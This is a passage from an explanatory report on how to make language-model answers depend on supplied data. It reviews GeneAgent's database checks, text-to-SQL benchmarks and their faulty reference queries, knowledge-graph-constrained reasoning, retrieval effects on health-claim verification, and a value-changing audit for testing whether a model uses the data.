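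The combined score had an advantage because the researchers trained it on fields with known answers, while agreement between samples needed no training. Even so, the experiment directly tests the missing check, which is comparing the value with the page. That comparison could reveal a consistent misreading, which the model usually repeated when sampled again.

### Checking gene functions against databases

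Biologists often find a group of genes that are active together and want to know what process they share. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, built a system that has GPT-4 propose an answer and then checks it against 18 biomedical databases:

1. GPT-4 names a biological process and explains what the genes do.
2. The system breaks the proposed name into claims, such as "these genes are involved in RTK signalling".
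3. It looks up the genes in the databases and marks each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted.
4. GPT-4 revises the name and explanation, and the system checks both.
5. GPT-4 writes the final version using the results.

The researchers compared this with GPT-4 using an ordinary prompt on 1,106 gene sets with known functions. For two of the three collections, they blocked the databases or search tools that would have returned the recorded names. The table shows how close the proposed names were in meaning to the recorded ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

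| Source of gene sets | GPT-4 | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology (1,000 sets) | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| NeST, cancer proteins (50 sets) | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| MSigDB (56 sets) | 0.722 | 0.736 |

The average gains were small, but GeneAgent produced 15 perfect matches, compared with three for GPT-4. The researchers report that GeneAgent also beat GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting, though they give no figures for this in the main text. They did not test voting.

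The checks were fairly reliable. Human reviewers agreed with 92% of GeneAgent's verdicts on 132 claims. GeneAgent sometimes rejected a correct name because the databases had too little information, or accepted a wrong one because it consulted an unsuitable database. Names that were close but not exact were often too general. For Gene Ontology sets with similarity scores between 0.7 and 0.9, 75% of the names were closer to a broader category than to the recorded function.

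GeneAgent also did well on seven new gene sets from mouse melanoma cells. For one set, it gave the expected answer, "Rap1 signaling pathway", while GPT-4 proposed a different pathway. But the expected names match pathway titles in KEGG, one of the databases GeneAgent can consult, and the researchers do not describe blocking KEGG for this test. The result may therefore reflect lookup more than biological discovery.

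These results concern gene functions that curators have recorded in words. They don't show how written steps or voting would handle measurements in chemistry or materials science, such as a melting point or a spectrum. Bahuguna found that voting often lowered accuracy on GPQA chemistry questions, but those questions test exam knowledge rather than the use of a supplied record.

### What each field can check

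| Field | Evidence | Can someone look it up? | Main errors in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Statutes, rulings and the facts of the case | Usually for statutes and rulings, but often not for disputed facts | Citing a real source that does not support the claim |
| Finance | Figures, notes and definitions in filings | Yes, if the system has the whole filing | Using the wrong figure or formula, or calculating wrongly |
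| Gene function | Database entries based on earlier research | Yes for well-studied genes, but not for unknown functions | Giving a related process or one that is too general |

Lookup is most useful in finance because the filing usually contains the exact figure. In law, a database can confirm what a statute says, but a judge may also have to decide whether a witness is telling the truth. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that searching legal texts can't establish whether someone was in a certain place at a certain time. In biology, databases are least complete where researchers most want new answers.

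Models copy information from a source more accurately than they reason from it. *Beyond Isolated Dots* (2025) had models fill in tables from documents in several fields. The models scored 81% to 96% on numbers they could copy directly, 34% to 59% on financial calculations and 27% to 46% on legal reasoning. A check that compares copied values with the source would therefore miss many of the errors in calculation and legal reasoning.

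## What makes a model's conclusion depend on the data?

A conclusion depends on the data when a program fetches the stored values and the answer has to use them. Running a database query is the most direct way to do this. Restricting a model to paths in a knowledge graph ties each reasoning step to the data, while putting retrieved evidence in the prompt only makes the model more likely to use it. Each of these methods can still fetch real data that answers a different question, so users also need a way to test the result.

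### Programs that calculate and queries that look up

Two groups had models write code instead of doing the arithmetic themselves in a chain of thought. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, to turn each word problem into a program, which a Python interpreter then ran. On GSM8K, this beat the much larger PaLM with chain-of-thought prompting by 15 percentage points. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) found an average gain of about 12% over chain-of-thought prompting across five sets of maths problems and three of financial questions.

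Take the invented company whose revenue rose from $400 million to $460 million, including $20 million from a business it bought. A model could write this program to find the growth without the purchase:

```python
revenue_2024 = 400
revenue_2025 = 460
purchased = 20
growth = (revenue_2025 - purchased - revenue_2024) / revenue_2024
```

The interpreter prevents arithmetic slips, but the model still has to type in the right figures.

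A database query avoids this problem because the model names only the columns to read, and the database supplies the values. In the football example, the SQL query returned Porto without the model writing the name of a capital. This is why altering the tables barely lowered GPT-4o's accuracy when it wrote queries in Kulkarni and colleagues' test. A model's memory can still affect the result through a filter. If the model recalls which country a club plays in and writes `WHERE country = 'Portugal'`, the result will depend on that memory instead of the club's row.

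### How well do models write queries?

BIRD is a benchmark of 12,751 questions about 95 databases. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query written by a person.

| System | Score on BIRD |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | 39.3% |
| ChatGPT with chain of thought, 2023 | 40.1% |
| Best system in July 2024 | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 72.8% |
| Gemini-SQL2, 2026 | 80.0% |
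| Best on the leaderboard in August 2026 | 82% |
| Data engineers and database students | 93.0% |

BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* reports the early scores and the human score. Chain-of-thought prompting raised ChatGPT's score by less than a point, while notes explaining what the codes and columns meant raised it by about 12.5 points, from 26.8%. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports the figures for GPT-5.5 and Gemini-SQL2.

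Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s, at a high cost per query. They also trained a cheaper model on questions that experts had checked, and it exceeded human-level accuracy.

Company databases can be far larger, with more than 1,000 columns, and querying them can take over 100 lines. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* tests models on such databases. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 10.1% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% on the original Spider benchmark. By May 2026, the top system scored 90.31% on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions. The software around the model makes a large difference, as systems built on Claude Sonnet 4 scored from 25.78% to 61.43%.

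### Queries that answer a different question

A query can run without errors and return exactly what the database holds, but still not answer the question asked. People also write such queries. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) checked the reference queries in text-to-SQL benchmarks. An AI agent flagged possible errors and SQL experts decided each case. They found errors in 52.8% of 498 BIRD questions and 62.8% of 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions.

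| What the question required | What the reference query did |
|---|---|
| The school with the most pupils in grades 1 to 12 | Counted kindergarten pupils as well |
| Weather near a given latitude and longitude | Swapped the two coordinates |
| The budget for an event | Did not add up the event's several budget rows |
| The driver with the slowest third lap | Sorted lap times as text, which puts 11 minutes below 2 minutes |

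In about 30% of the faulty BIRD examples, the error was an ambiguous question. One question, for instance, mentioned a "doctor's diagnosis" when two tables had a diagnosis column. A model can resolve this kind of ambiguity by asking the user, but not by writing a better query. *BIRD-INTERACT*, a benchmark of conversations about databases, is based on the observation that real database work mostly takes several turns.

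Jin and Zhu then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and re-scored 16 systems. On average, about 16 answers per system changed from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. The old and new rankings correlated only weakly (0.32).

These findings make the leaderboard scores hard to interpret. BIRD's official scores come from a hidden test set that Jin and Zhu could not check, and the Spider team revised its reference queries after the audit. A score of 82% on BIRD means that a system usually gets the same result as the reference query, which may be wrong.

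The lap-time error also shows how a faulty query can pass a test. In the original data, sorting the times as text happened to give the right driver. Jin and Zhu had to add a lap of just over 11 minutes before the faulty query and the correct one returned different results.

### Voting on the results of queries

Self-consistency can use queries in place of chains of thought. A program samples several queries, runs each one and returns the most common result. Suppose a student club keeps this invented table, and someone asks which event has the largest budget:

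| Event | Item | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Spring fair | Food | $300 |
| Spring fair | Posters | $50 |
| Open day | Food | $320 |

The answer is the spring fair, with $350 in total. A model might write these five queries:

| Query | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorts the rows by amount and takes the first | Open day |
| 2 | Finds the highest amount, then its event | Open day |
| 3 | Ranks the rows and keeps rank 1 | Open day |
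| 4 | Adds up each event's rows and takes the largest total | Spring fair |
| 5 | Misspells a column name | Error |

Running the queries improves the vote. The program can discard query 5 because it failed, and it can detect that the first three queries return the same answer although their code differs. None of the results contains an arithmetic error or a remembered figure. But the vote still returns the open day, because three queries treated each row as a whole budget. More samples won't help if most of them share that misreading.

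A model can answer questions about a table by reasoning in words or by running Python commands on the table. Combining the two methods can help, because they tend to fail differently. *Rethinking Tabular Data Understanding with Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) tested both with GPT-3.5 on 837 questions from WikiTableQuestions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer in words | 59.5% |
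| One answer with Python | 55.9% |
| Vote over ten answers in words | 66.4% |
| Vote over ten answers with Python | 61.4% |
| Vote over five of each | 73.1% |

The mixed vote beat the better single-method vote by almost 7 points with the same number of samples. In a sample of 50 errors from each method, the most common cause was misreading the table when reasoning in words (42%) and faulty code when using Python (38%). One Python answer treated a table's "Total" row as one of the years. Python was also much more sensitive to layout. When the researchers swapped the table's rows and columns, its accuracy fell to 12.5%, while reasoning in words scored 51.1%.

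The gain from mixing looks smaller in later work. *TableMaster* (2025) reports 74.98% for a vote over five chains of thought, 63.97% for a vote over five programs, and 77.46% for a mixed vote over five of each. The mixed vote used twice as many samples, so mixing may explain only part of the 2.5-point gain.

A mixed vote doesn't guarantee grounding either. Liu and colleagues gave priority to the answers in words because these were more accurate overall. If five chains of thought produce Lisbon from the model's memory and five programs return Porto from the table, breaking the tie this way gives Lisbon. Someone who needs the recorded value would do better to give priority to the programs, or to check the table when the vote is split.

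### Steps tied to a graph

A model's reasoning can be checked against a knowledge graph at every step. In *Grounding LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Amayuelas, Sain and colleagues (2025) searched the graph after each written step and added the result to the prompt before the next one. In one version, the model chose among four actions: find an entity, read one of its properties, list its neighbours or count them. In the other, a program picked out the entities in each step and searched the graph around them, much as Think-on-Graph does.

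They tested Llama 3.1 models on GRBench, whose questions come with graphs of diseases, books and academic papers. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much wording an answer shares with the reference answer.

| Method | Healthcare | Biology papers | Materials science papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.7 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Text search | 10.3 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
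| Text search plus neighbouring entities | 18.0 | 38.9 | 41.1 |
| One chain, with the model choosing actions | 33.5 | 50.0 | 49.6 |
| Several branches, with the model choosing actions | 40.3 | 64.5 | 61.4 |

Most of the improvement came from access to the graph, since few models could recall details about millions of papers. The study did not test written steps without the graph, so it can't show what the steps added by themselves. Exploring three branches at a time and keeping the most promising ones helped further. Merging branches did not help, because the models struggled to combine facts found in different places.

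Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still write things that the graph doesn't contain. For example, if a search puts "Porto" in the prompt, the model can still write "Lisbon".

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) removes that freedom while the model writes a path. A program stores the valid paths in a trie, a tree in which paths that begin the same way share a branch. The model can then choose only tokens that continue one of these paths. After "Portugal → has capital →", the invented football graph allows only "Porto". Even if the model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 99%, the program rules it out. The restriction applies only to the path, so the model could still misstate the answer in the text that follows.

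A path can also exist in the graph but answer the wrong question. If the football graph recorded Davi Orrel as a citizen of Norway, then Davi Orrel → Norway → Oslo would be a valid path, but the question is about the country where the player's club is. *CoG* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that followed the relation "contains" when it needed "adjoins". An early wrong relation can bring in many irrelevant entities, and the search may never recover. The paper's method compares each choice with the patterns of relations that answered similar questions, and goes back to an earlier step when the search gets stuck.

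### When retrieved evidence helps and when it distracts

Often the prompt doesn't include the evidence, and a program has to search for it. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) tested this on 1,752 health claims from five collections. A system had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The study compared the claim alone, the claim with abstracts found by searching PubMed (a database of biomedical papers), and the claim with the collection's own reference evidence.

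| Input | Trained classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.547 | 0.331 |
| With retrieved abstracts | 0.386 | 0.343 |
| With reference evidence | 0.692 | 0.648 |

(The scores are macro-F1, which averages performance on the three verdicts. The language models gave only a verdict here.)

The language models could use good evidence, which almost doubled their score. The retrieved abstracts gave them hardly any of that benefit and made the classifiers worse. For one classifier, BioBERT, retrieval corrected some wrong verdicts (a "rescue" rate of 13.5%) but made some right ones wrong (a "distraction" rate of 28.2%).

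The average combines very different results across the collections. With retrieval, the language models' score rose from 0.118 to 0.502 on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, but fell from 0.257 to 0.224 on PUBHEALTH, which covers public-health news and misinformation. The search found the recorded source among its first ten results for about 90% of the PubMedQA questions but only 5% of the PUBHEALTH claims. An abstract on a related topic can contain convincing vocabulary without showing whether the claim is true.

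When Deka and Singh used retrieval only for collections where it had helped, the language models' score rose to 0.381 and the classifiers' to 0.567. They chose those collections after seeing the test results, so a real system would probably gain less.

Whether retrieval improves a model's accuracy can depend on how well it searches. In *PubMed Reasoner* (Zhang, Liu and Murai, 2026), GPT-4o scored 73.3% on PubMedQA when it answered after a single search. This was below the 75.2% listed for GPT-4o without retrieval on a public leaderboard, where the conditions may have differed. The score rose to 78.3% when the system checked its search terms against the titles and abstracts they returned, revised those terms, and then read articles in batches until it had enough evidence.

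Structured sources can help in the same way when they contain the relation that the question asks about. In *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, Joy and Su (2026) retrieved triples from more than 60 biomedical sources and added them to the prompt as sentences. On 798 questions about which gene explains a drug's effect on a disease, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose about 25 points to 75.8%, while the stronger GPT-4o's rose about 9 points to 78.6%. Overall accuracy did not improve on questions that asked for a drug. The drugs and diseases in the questions already had database identifiers, which made the search easier than it would be with a user's own wording.

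### Checking an answer after the model gives it

A simple check requires the model to cite a cell for every value it uses, giving the table, row, column and value. A program then looks up each cell. In the football example, the citation "countries, row 21, capital, Lisbon" would fail because the cell contains Porto. The check requires no judgement, but it doesn't detect when the model cites the wrong cell or leaves out one that matters. In the question about Asia-Pacific revenue, the wrong company total would have passed because it was a real figure from the filing.

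Citations to prose are harder to check because someone has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Deka and Singh asked two biotechnology students to review 100 answers in which models had written out their evidence. The students agreed about the evidence in 56 cases, and they found the evidence at least partly supported in only 11 of those. GeneAgent avoids some of this difficulty by breaking a claim into parts that can be confirmed against a database.

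For queries, the check has to compare the code with the question. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) presents two verifiers that do this. One translates the query back into English and looks for differences from the original question. The school query might come back as "the school with the most pupils from kindergarten to grade 12", when the question asked about grades 1 to 12. The other runs the query on small invented inputs and examines the results, as in software testing.

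The verifiers flagged 64% of the errors made by a leading query-writing system, so the system could decline to answer instead of returning a wrong result. They missed the rest. A language model that interprets "K-12" as grades 1 to 12 when writing a query could make the same mistake when translating it back. Over two-thirds of the apparent failures the verifiers examined came from errors in the answer key, which is further evidence of faulty benchmarks.

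### Changing a value and asking again

Researchers use altered data to test models, but any user can do the same with a copy of their own data:

1. Choose a value that the answer should depend on, and change it enough to change the answer.
2. Work out the correct answer for both versions by hand or with a trusted query.
3. Ask the model the same question about each version, in separate conversations so that the first answer can't influence the second.
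4. Compare its answers with the expected ones.
5. Change a value that shouldn't matter, and check that the answer stays the same.

An auditor could change the note for the company whose revenue rose from $400 million to $460 million, so that the purchased business brought in $40 million instead of $20 million. The model's figure for growth without the purchase should then fall from 10% to 5%.

| Answer before | Answer after | Likely explanation |
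|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | The model used the note correctly |
| 15% | 15% | It ignored the note |
| 9.1% | 4.8% | It used the note but divided by 2025 revenue without the purchase, not by 2024 revenue |
| 10% | 10% | It recalled the answer or took it from somewhere else |

The third row shows why step 2 matters. The answer changed with the data, so it was grounded in the note, but the formula was wrong both times. The answer in the last row would look correct to someone who asked only once. This is a real risk with a well-known company, because its growth figures may have been in the model's training data.

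The same test works on queries. In the club's table, cutting the poster budget from $50 to $10 should change the answer from the spring fair to the open day, because the fair's total falls to $310. A query that ignores the totals returns the open day both times. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for developers by generating databases with duplicates, missing values and other awkward cases until a model's query and the reference query return different results. It needs a correct reference query, just as the manual audit needs a correct expected answer.

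One run of each version isn't enough, because the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a model reads the altered value in 80% of its runs and relies on memory in the other 20%. A single run will miss the problem 80% of the time, while five runs will reveal it 67% of the time. The separate answers are also more informative for this purpose than a majority vote. The majority answer from five runs would match the table 94% of the time, which is useful to someone who wants the answer but hides how often the model ignores the data.

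A model's answer may point out that the changed table disagrees with a well-known fact, which is fine as long as the answer also gives the value in the table. The audit covers only the cells and questions chosen for testing, so it makes sense to start with the values that would do most harm if the model failed to use them, such as a patient's allergy or the limit on a loan. ContraTable's results suggest including questions that join several tables, since some models that passed every simple lookup failed on those.
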